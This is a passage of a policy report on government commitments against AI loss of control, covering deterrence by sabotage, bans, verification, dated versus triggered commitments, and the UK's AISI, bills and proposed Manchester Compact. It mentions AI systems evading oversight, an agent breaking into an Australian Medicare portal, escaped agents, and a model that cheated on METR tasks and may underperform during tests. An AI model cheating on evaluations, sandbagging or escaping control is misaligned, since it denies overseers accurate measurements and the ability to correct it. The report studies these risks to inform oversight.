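| Verification | A consortium with industry, test hardware, prizes, a verifiable data centre, research programmes, and monitoring by intelligence agencies | Rivals can check that others are keeping to a limit |
| Resilience | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and pathogens | An escaped system finds fewer weaknesses |
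| The American lead | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines; less copying of US models; secure weights; more electricity and data centres | US developers can spend time on safety without being overtaken |
| Diplomacy | Joint guidelines with China; cooperation among national AI institutes | Countries recognise the same danger signs |

Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 468* that these measures would give countries, especially the United States, more options. He co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in how his industry is regulated, but his point seems right for most of the measures. A prize for verification technology easily passes all five tests, because the sponsor pays only for a solution and could use it in many kinds of agreement.

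The measures to extend the American lead fit the tests less well. More electricity and more data centres would also speed up the research that the letter's signatories worry about. IFP answers that a longer lead gives the US time to be careful, but this helps only if the government or the companies use the time that way. Tighter export controls might also make China less willing to agree on joint guidelines. The tests also do not show whether the measures would be enough, since a government could adopt all 23 without regretting any and still be unable to stop a dangerous project.

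The recommendations do not commit the government to slowing anything down. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

### Prohibition, deterrence and the fear of falling behind

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. It argues that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that losing control of one could mean human extinction. If that is right, pacing is too risky, because companies would keep moving towards the danger while officials tried to recognise a threshold in time. Gruetzemacher's distinction gives this argument some support, since only prevention helps when control cannot be regained.

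A ban would have to cover something that inspectors can measure before the system exists, such as the computing power used to train it. But IFP estimates that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If so, a developer could build an equally capable model a year later with a tenth of the computing power, and the legal limit would have to fall just as fast. A broad ban might also deprive people of new medicines and economic growth. ControlAI's supporters can reply that a delay is worth accepting if the alternative is extinction, but that depends on how likely extinction is, and experts disagree most about that.

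Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to pause voluntarily, so they propose that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. A state that rushed to build it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would threaten to sabotage the project, using methods that range from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a physical attack on a data centre. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

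To keep deterrence by threat of sabotage stable, states would have to make clear in advance what would provoke them, give each other some view into their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. Even then, deterrence would do little about an accident in a project that no rival considered threatening. It also depends on seeing the project in time, and progress from better algorithms leaves fewer outward signs than a new building. A state that attacked because it misread a rival's project could start a war over a system that posed no danger. A country that cannot carry out such sabotage gets no deterrent of its own, although it would suffer from a loss of control elsewhere.

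Opponents of any slowdown worry most about rivals. IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, two months would remain. But Chinese companies train partly on the output of American models, so an American pause would probably slow them somewhat too. IFP cites an industry estimate that preventing this training could add about seven months to the lead. IFP thinks tighter controls could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. Theft of a model's weights could erase it, and IFP says well-resourced states can already steal them.

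### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about how far automated research will speed up AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see the growing role of AI in companies' research as evidence that full automation is coming. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If progress stays steady, governments have time to develop verification before they need it. A sudden acceleration would make an early ban, or a threat of sabotage, look more reasonable.

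People also disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Those who expect alignment research to succeed in time have good reason to want the most careful country to build one first, but the order hardly matters to those who expect the research to fail, because they think whichever country finishes first will lose control. Present experiments cannot settle this because they test much weaker systems.

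The remaining dispute is about what rivals would do. If China would continue regardless, pausing alone would mostly give away the US lead. If China also fears losing control, as Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning implies it should, the two governments have reason to negotiate, though neither could easily trust the other's promise today. IFP points out that a reliable agreement would currently require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so an attempt to pace development could become a complete pause.

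A government can start paying for better verification before it decides between pacing, prohibition and deterrence, because verification would help with all three. Inspectors would need it to enforce a ban, and CAISI would need it to know when a company had crossed a threshold. It would also make sabotage by mistake less likely and let a government that fears falling behind check whether its rival had slowed down.

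## How should commitments be divided between the short, medium and long term?

A government can start funding verification research this year, but a treaty that relies on the results may be a decade away. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan mostly about growth, divided its main actions between the next three months, the next six months, and the "next 12 months and beyond". The last period covered nearly the whole decade.

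### The British timetable of 2021

Ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", and they made three promises about long-term safety. Within six months, the government would set up horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change, to improve its awareness of AI safety. In the long-term band, officials would work with national security, defence and leading researchers on reducing catastrophic risks. The Office for AI, which was in charge of the strategy, would also coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. This last promise had no date, because it was in the governance chapter but not in the timetable.

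The UK government's *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022) reported on progress ten months after the strategy was published. It listed dozens of measures, including scholarships for data scientists and an AI-assisted crop map of England, but none of the strategy's three measures on long-term safety.

The government eventually did much of the work. It promised horizon scanning again in its White Paper of March 2023, according to JD Supra's *The UK's New AI Proposals*. In February 2024, almost two years after the original six-month period ended, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* announced a new team to monitor AI risks across the economy. A minister then told Parliament that the Central AI Risk Function kept a register of these risks and would publish it from spring 2024, as Parallel Parliament records.

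The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. The prime minister had by then ordered a new taskforce, and within 11 weeks it had researchers with over 50 years of combined experience. Its advisory board included AI scientists and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which is roughly the cooperation on catastrophic risks that ministers had promised two years earlier. The taskforce became AISI, which had more than 30 technical researchers by the following spring. The 2021 strategy probably deserves little credit for this, because a later political decision brought in the staff.

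The White Paper's own delay shows how dates make commitments easier to check. Ministers had promised it for early 2022. In July 2022 they postponed it to the end of the year, and it came out on 29 March 2023, as *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023) notes, so anyone could see that it was a year late. The work on catastrophic risks can't be shown to be late in the same way, because its timeframe of "12 months and beyond" has no end date.

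The wording also affected how easily the actions could be checked. Four of the ten short-term actions began with "publish", and the 2022 report lists all four documents as published. The safety actions began with "establish", "coordinate" and "work with", which an official could claim to have done after a few meetings. The government had planned to publish numerical indicators of progress at regular intervals, but in July 2022 it was still developing them. It had also expected the AI Council, a group of outside experts, to hold it to account. The UK government's *AI Council* page dates the council's final meeting to 21 June 2023, less than two years into the ten-year plan.

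### Six things to check

A reader can check a commitment if it has an action, an owner, a date, money, a test of completion and published evidence. Few promises have all six. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised among other things to look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not). In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the announcement contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

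A checkable version of the promise might look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Question it answers | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What will exist that does not exist now? | A 24-hour line for developers, hospitals and network operators to report AI incidents and near misses |
| Owner | Who has to explain a failure? | The director of AISI |
| Date | When is it late? | 30 June 2027 |
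| Money | Can the owner afford it? | £3 million a year, enough for about 25 staff |
| Test of completion | Does it work? | An officer with authority to act answers 19 of 20 unannounced test calls within ten minutes |
| Published evidence | How can the public tell? | AISI publishes the test results and the number of reports every six months |

Governments are most tempted to leave out the test of completion. Without it, the director could meet the deadline by connecting the line to an answering machine. The line is meant to reach someone who can act, so a good test checks whether it does.

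Published evidence is more common in plans for economic growth. In January 2026, an update to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* counted 38 of 50 actions as complete and pointed readers to an online dashboard with details of each. This is far better than the 2021 arrangement, although the government still assesses its own progress. Evidence about loss of control is harder to publish because, for example, a list of hospitals with weak networks would help an attacker. An auditor with security clearance could read the list and publish only whether the hospitals had passed.

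If promises have to be checkable, officials may choose whatever is easiest to measure. It is easier to count the people at a training course than to find out whether they could stop an escaped agent. A government cannot promise that alignment research will produce a discovery by a certain date, but it can commit to publishing the failures as well as the successes.

### What belongs in each period

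The short term could cover about the first six months, when officials have to rely on the powers, staff and budgets they already have. They can name a duty officer and a deputy, exchange emergency numbers with developers, and find out which hospitals have given AI agents control of equipment. They should also run an exercise early, because it may show that the rest of the plan is wrong. If the developer in the exercise refuses to freeze its agent and no minister can order it to, the government will know that it needs a law giving ministers that power.

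New laws, new staff and reporting systems belong in the medium term, from about six months to three years. For example, UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that the Australian government released 18 recommendations on 10 November after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal. Agencies can start strengthening their own cybersecurity straight away, but mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour would need new legal duties, and the recommended changes to criminal law would have to go through Parliament.

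Separable power networks, treaties and most research programmes take longer than three years. They should be classed as long-term by their finish date, because many of them have to start immediately. A power company that needs new generators by 2031 may have to order them in 2028, and a diplomat can circulate a draft treaty long before inspectors have the equipment to enforce it. Each long-term commitment therefore needs a step in the first year, with its own owner and date. Without one, the commitment is likely to fail, as the 2021 promise on catastrophic risks did.

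### When one commitment has to wait for another

The reporting line in the table can open without a new law because using it is voluntary, but this also means companies can report late. The agent got into the Australian portal in June, but according to UA.News, OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September. The government could penalise a company for a delay like that only if reporting were a legal duty.

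Suppose officials need three months to define a reportable incident, Parliament needs 12 months to pass the bill, and the detailed regulations take another six. The duty to report can then start after 21 months. Suppose it also takes 12 months to hire and train the people who will read the reports. If the finance ministry funds them while Parliament is still debating, they will be ready in time. If it waits until the bill has passed, they will be ready only after 27 months, and for the first six months companies will send reports to an office that can't handle them.

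A government can save time by adding the reporting duty to a bill that is already in Parliament. In October 2026, Britain was considering adding it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had reached the House of Lords. But a bill written for another purpose may have the wrong scope. Polo warned that the duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. If so, a developer that found its own agent misbehaving would not have to report it.

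Other commitments depend on each other in less obvious ways. The power to shut down a data centre has to wait until hospitals have manual fallbacks, and a treaty that limits training has to wait until verification improves. Planners should therefore identify what each commitment depends on and schedule that first.

### Why the calendar fits AI badly

AI may change a great deal during a three-year plan. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With a doubling every four months, it grows 2^3 = 8-fold in one year and 2^9 = 512-fold in three.

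Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If it doubled every four months, models could complete tasks that take a person about two months after one year, and tasks that take about ten years after three. Officials who reviewed a plan once a year would then face models that could complete tasks eight times as long as at the previous review.

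This is an extrapolation, and it is very sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives 1,024-fold growth over three years. Fist and colleagues give doubling times of seven months for software development and five months for cybersecurity, which imply about 35-fold and 147-fold growth over the same period.

Evidence also suggests that the horizon overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. Success on most of METR's tasks is easy to check, which makes it easier to train models to do them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI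 internally to argue that the real research tasks AI can do are much shorter than the charts project. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

Other evidence points to faster progress. METR also spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. These tasks are also easy to check, so Naam's objection applies to this estimate too.

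A government can't tell from this whether AI systems will get a little better or vastly better during its three-year plan. It would be unwise to build the plan around either the 512-fold figure or the assumption that today's systems will still be typical at the last deadline.

### Dates and triggers

Dated commitments, such as those with deadlines in the 2024 US national security memorandum, fall due on a set date. A triggered commitment takes effect when a stated capability or event occurs, so it applies sooner if AI progresses faster than expected. If progress stalls, the government doesn't spend money on a danger that has not arrived.

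In 2024, Britain considered a similar proposal, described by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), to use "dynamic thresholds" to decide which AI systems future regulations would cover. The thresholds could combine the computing power used in training with tests of dangerous capabilities. Officials can measure computing power before a model is finished. Capability tests are a better guide to danger, but they come later and their results are easier to dispute.

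METR's (2026) measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the dispute can be. The model cheated on some tasks, and METR got a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If a law had set a trigger at 40 hours, the developer could have cited the first figure to argue that the model had not reached it, and its critics could have cited the other two. If time horizons double every four months, the lowest and highest figures are about 18 months of progress apart.

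Someone therefore needs the authority to declare that a trigger has been met. The developer has the best information but also the strongest reason to deny it. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Ajeya Cotra of METR concludes from Anthropic's safety policy and her colleagues' report that the company has probably crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. But Anthropic wrote the policy, so her conclusion doesn't bind the company. The public also can't check her conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The company's reason, according to Infobae, was that confidential details might speed up other developers.

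A minister is accountable to voters but will hear from companies that a declaration would lead to job losses. It seems best to have the testing institute make the declaration within, say, 14 days, and to let the minister overrule it only by publishing reasons. The institute would need a legal right to see the models, since a developer could otherwise avoid the trigger by refusing access.

A company can also evade a trigger that applies only to released models by keeping its best model for internal use. If the law names a particular test, the company can limit the computing power the model gets during that test, or the model may underperform without being told to. The government can evade its own trigger by never commissioning the measurement. A good rule would cover internal models, use several tests, and treat the trigger as met if the institute has no valid result by a set date. This deadline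 will sometimes cause a false alarm, so the response should be easy to carry out and reverse, such as extra monitoring.

Triggers also have to allow for the time it takes to respond. Suppose ministers want the reporting duty in force before AI can do a year's work, or about 2,000 hours, unaided. The duty takes 21 months to introduce, and in that time the length of task AI can do unaided would grow about 38-fold if it doubled every four months. The government would therefore have to start introducing the duty when AI can do tasks of no more than 2,000 / 38, or about 53 hours, which is only a little above METR's latest estimate.

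For this reason, it makes sense to set dates for building things, such as laws, teams and power networks, and triggers for using them. For example, a government might commit to giving a minister, by a fixed date, the power to freeze AI agents, and the minister would then use it whenever an agent keeps running after its operator has tried to stop it. For expensive projects, a commitment can fall due when the trigger is met or on a final date, whichever comes first. A missed date is easy to see, but that may not make a government act.

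The table below shows an illustrative schedule, starting in January 2027, for a country with frontier developers and a testing institute. It is not any government's plan, and the sums and pass marks are guesses. Each period has one commitment for each of three tasks: anticipating, preparing and defending. The reporting line opens before the reporting duty takes effect, and verification research produces a prototype before negotiators finish a treaty.

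| Period and task | Action | Owner | Due | Money | Test of completion and published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: anticipate | Open a 24-hour line for AI incidents and near misses | Director of the testing institute | 30 June 2027 | £3 million a year | An officer answers 19 of 20 test calls within ten minutes; results every six months |
| Short: prepare | Run an exercise with every frontier developer, starting with an escaped agent | Head of civil emergencies | 31 May 2027 | £1 million | Teams trace and freeze the simulated agent within two hours; a public summary of what failed |
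| Short: defend | List all AI agents that control hospital equipment and cut access they do not need | Health minister | 30 June 2027 | £4 million | Inspectors find no unlisted agent in 50 hospitals; the number of agents and of connections cut |
| Medium: anticipate | Bring in a legal duty for developers to report incidents and new internal models | Technology minister | Bill by 31 March 2027; duty in force by 31 December 2028 | £8 million a year | Every developer passes an unannounced reporting drill; yearly figures for late reports |
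| Medium: prepare | Recruit 40 reserve experts with security clearance, and call them up when an agent reaches an essential service | Head of the cyber agency | Recruitment by 31 December 2028; call-up on the trigger | £5 million a year | At least 30 report for duty within four hours of a test call; yearly results |
| Medium: defend | Require a manual fallback wherever AI agents operate the power grid | Energy regulator | Before a company gives agents control, or by 31 December 2029 for existing agents | £2 million a year for inspections; companies pay for the fallback | Engineers run one district without AI for 24 hours; each company's result |
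| Long: anticipate | Develop a way to detect secret AI training in a data centre | Chief scientific adviser | Prototype by 31 December 2028; working system by 31 December 2030 | £60 million in total | Inspectors catch at least 19 of 20 hidden training runs; methods and failure rates |
| Long: prepare | Agree a treaty on freezing agents across borders, with inspections of data centres | Foreign minister | Draft by 31 December 2027; in force by 31 December 2031 | £2 million a year | Each partner freezes a test agent within an hour of a request; the treaty text and drill results |
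| Long: defend | Build a secure data centre for testing the most capable models | Technology minister | Design by 31 December 2027; construction starts when a model completes every step of self-replication in one test run in ten, or on 1 January 2030 if earlier | £250 million | Hired attackers fail to extract a model's weights in 30 days; an auditor's statement of the result |

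## What has the United Kingdom committed to?

Hardly any of the British government's actual promises would fill every column of that schedule. They are spread across speeches, press releases, a bill and a letter. Those with dates and money attached are mostly about cyberattacks. On loss of control, ministers have so far mainly promised to study the problem.

### The institutions and plans

AISI is the most important part of the UK's commitments. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who Sunak recalled were themselves surprised by the pace of development. He announced the institute that November. Its aim, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to keep Britain and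 the world from being surprised by advances in AI.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name with examples of misuse, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and loss of control was not among them. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI "could undermine human control". His *Letter AI Security Institute* added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed. So loss of control stayed within AISI's remit, although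 ministers talked about it less than misuse.

AISI tests models before their release, advises ministers and allied governments, and by its own account has given more than £15 million in grants for outside research. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The latest Budget allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This is on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It is unclear how much of the money will go to AISI or to work on loss of control.

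The Central AI Risk Function keeps the government's register of AI risks, and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads the wider work on AI. The Government Cyber Action Plan covers public bodies' own computer systems. A National Cyber Action Plan, meant to protect businesses and the public as well, is due on 9 December 2026.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only one of these measures that would create legal duties. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to report a break-in by an AI agent just as it would one by a human hacker. These reports would help the government notice an escaped AI system that attacked one of these organisations, though perhaps a day late, but would not reveal one that was quietly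 renting computers.

### Who is in charge of loss of control?

It is unclear which department is now responsible for dealing with loss of control. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office answered for loss of control in the National Risk Register, while the science ministry answered for preparedness and cited AISI's research. Departmental reorganisation later that year has made the division harder to follow. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office issued a package of AI measures with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, the government's cyber agency) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Narayan's speech that day came from the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, AISI's website still listed the institute under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

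The Cabinet Office seems the most likely owner. It was the lead publisher of both the package and the speech, and it is already responsible for the risk register. Narayan also has a seat at the cabinet table, which he said the prime minister gave him because the government takes the risks of AI seriously. But someone who has to report an escaped agent at night needs a named official to phone.

Parliament also needs to know who is responsible. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet AISI but received no confirmation for almost two months. On 7 September it wrote to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, to press for an urgent meeting. The delay may have had an innocent cause, such as the change of prime minister that month, but MPs cannot find out whether AISI has kept its promises if they struggle to arrange a meeting with it.

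On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he would chair. The committee could decide which department leads on loss of control, but it could not do the duty officer's job because ministers would first have to be reached and briefed.

### The package of 12 October 2026

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out six measures. Their verbs show how far the government has committed itself:

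- **Cyber defence:** the government will "put frontier AI to work" on strengthening its defences. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems.
- **The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill:** the government will "explore strengthening" parts of the Bill and the wider rules, to protect essential services from AI risks that include loss of control. The summary at the top is weaker still, with stronger protections "to be considered".
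- **Incidents involving AI agents:** the NCSC and AISI have begun work to "look at" how the country should respond.
- **Near misses:** the government will "look at" how people can identify and report them, and how others can learn from them quickly.
- **Model testing:** AISI's scientists are "now conducting" evaluations of the latest models.
- **Verification:** the government will give details "in the coming months" of its support for ways to check developers' claims about their systems.

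Only the cyber defence programme and the model tests were already producing results. The government promised only to explore the Bill and to look at agents and near misses, so it could keep those promises and still decide not to act on any of them.

The package goes beyond a general expression of concern by citing loss of control as a reason to strengthen a bill already in Parliament. The Cabinet Office describes loss of control as the risk of autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. This definition is about as broad as RAND's and probably covers the attack on Hugging Face. It does not cover passive loss of control, such as a hospital becoming unable to run its wards without AI, because no system would be evading oversight.

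The work on AI agents may be the most useful item. The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for, and that responding will take new expertise. This is close to the argument for giving loss of control its own part in a strategy. Eight months earlier, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had published a paper on the gaps in how the government manages the risk. A plan from the NCSC and AISI with named people and triggers would close some of those gaps, but it would still depend on emergency powers that ministers currently lack.

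The package has no timetable and puts no obligation on developers, as the Ada Lovelace Institute complained. The announcement also gives some support to Nuala Polo's worry that any reporting duty would fall on the victims of an incident. The Cabinet Office intends to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", meaning hospitals, utilities and the like. If developers had been the main target, the announcement would probably have included them in that list.

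The closest thing to a government reply is in the announcement, which presents the measures as first steps. This approach has some merit, because a badly drafted duty to report near misses could overwhelm a small team with trivial reports, and hospital managers know better than ministers what their staff could deliver. But a government can still set a date for finishing a consultation.

Narayan makes a better argument in his speech, which is that a government needs institutions with expertise as well as laws. He recalled that early laws to protect children in British factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833, it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has the opposite problem from those inspectors, who were too few to enforce the law they had. It has over a hundred experts, but no law requires developers to give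 them access.

### AISI's access to American models

The weakness of that position became public in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the report in the House of Commons, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". Three months earlier, on 16 June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had been able to examine two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) records.

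By 12 October AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with leading developers and the US government. It did not name the models, so the announcement does not show whether Anthropic had handed over the one in the report. The mention of the US government suggests that British access may depend on it as well as on the companies, but the Cabinet Office did not explain what part American officials played.

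When a developer refuses early access, AISI can wait for the public release and test the model then, as any customer could. By that time the company may have been using the model internally for months, so AISI would miss the period when an early warning is most valuable. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, the head of Datactic, suggests that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

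This would give AISI some leverage over any developer that wants British customers. But a company could respond by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere, or not at all, and British hospitals and banks would then lose access to the best defensive tools while attackers abroad kept theirs. The condition would also do little about models that a company never intends to sell. It seems worth having for released models, provided the law also lets AISI ask any company operating in Britain which models it is running internally.

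In return, AISI's tests help developers find problems before their customers do. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI after it evaluated Mythos. She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. A developer would find it harder to refuse several of these governments at once than Britain alone.

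### The promised AI bill

Before it came to power, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The action and its target are clear, but the promise has no deadline, so nobody can say when the government has broken it.

By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a Labour supporter, attributed the delay to competing priorities. Burnham inherited the commitment when he became prime minister in July 2026, promising major reform (Cavanaugh and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In October, Narayan said the government would legislate "wherever necessary", which lets the government decide when legislation is needed. The Prime Minister's Office named only one bill in its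 announcement of 30 November, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for the promised law has become much stronger. In 2024 it rested largely on what AI might be able to do in the future. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the chancellor has told banks to prepare for a major security event. The cyber bill requires the likely victims to defend themselves better, so it does not replace the duties that the manifesto promised for the companies that build the models.

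Supporters of an AI bill want different things from it. Ritchie would be content with regulation of the most powerful models. The LabourList contributor wants the bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. Developers now show AISI their models voluntarily, and they might share much less if it could prosecute them, though the report about Anthropic suggests that voluntary cooperation can end anyway. Leaving testing with AISI and giving enforcement to another body could limit the loss of cooperation, but the two would have to share information quickly.

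The government could also first pass a short bill that covers only access to models and incident reporting. AISI's work depends most on these two duties, and Parliament could impose them without deciding whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to build better AI. He asked them to publish the four-page letter, and it appeared the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to a summary by the business publication Inc. Russia, the letter draws on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations.

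The letter's central claim is about recursive self-improvement without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also write that today's safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

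The main evidence comes from inside the companies. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. At OpenAI's normal prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic has not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing new models.

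De Zoete and Burnikell argue that even partial automation is dangerous, because AI systems may produce more code and more experiments than people can check. OpenAI's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day checking the agents' work. At the start of the year, that allowed an hour of checking for every hour of agent work, but with 48 hours of agent work a day, it allows only five minutes. The company would then have to let other AI systems do much of the checking, and any mistakes they missed could carry over into the next generation of models.

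These numbers measure activity better than they measure progress. Forty-eight hours of agent work may include many failed attempts, and a task that Claude leads may be one of the easier ones. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledge that much of the data comes from the developers' own estimates. They also write that AI could be slowed down by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. They think automation could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but they do not know when it will or by how much.

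The letter is a warning from a well-informed body that does not claim to know the answer. It justifies steps that would do little harm if the warning proves wrong. AISI plans to publish draft standards within weeks on monitoring frontier models, on openness about automated research, and on managing risks. But the standards will be voluntary, so developers can ignore them. The letter itself criticises the current arrangement, in which developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and outsiders often cannot check what they do.

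One advantage of voluntary standards is that AISI can draft them long before Parliament could pass a law. A later law could make them compulsory, which some developers might even welcome. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in a 30 November essay aimed at the US Congress that only a law could ensure that every company complied.

Burnham could also have tied an action to one of the letter's numbers, for example by promising to introduce the AI bill once Claude or any other model led half of its developer's research tasks. Developers would have to supply the figure and could dispute or manipulate it, so AISI would need the right to inspect the records behind it. As it stands, the share of research tasks led by a model could double without obliging the government to act.

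### The Manchester Compact

Burnham answered the letter on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the House of Commons' committees question the prime minister. He wants countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

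- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can see when it goes wrong and intervene.
- **Openness:** developers are frank about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
- **Independent checks:** outside experts can examine whether developers are managing those risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

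Control is the most important guardrail here and the hardest to turn into a commitment. According to AISI, nobody has reliable evidence that current techniques would keep much more capable systems under control, so a government that promised control could not be sure of achieving it. The commitment would also need to define "control". Otherwise, a company could say that humans remain in charge even if its AI systems do nine-tenths of its research and a few employees approve the results without understanding them.

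The guardrails on openness and independent checks are easier to test. For example, countries could agree that developers must report an escaped agent within an hour, and that each national institute may examine a model before its developer uses it to build the next one. Britain would first have to decide whether to put such rules into its own law. Other governments may object if Britain, as host, asks them for independent checks while its own institute depends on the goodwill of American companies.

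The G20 is an ambitious choice of forum. It includes both the United States and China, so a compact there could cover most frontier developers. But G20 agreements are not legally binding and usually need every member's consent, so the compact may contain little beyond the principle that humans should stay in control.

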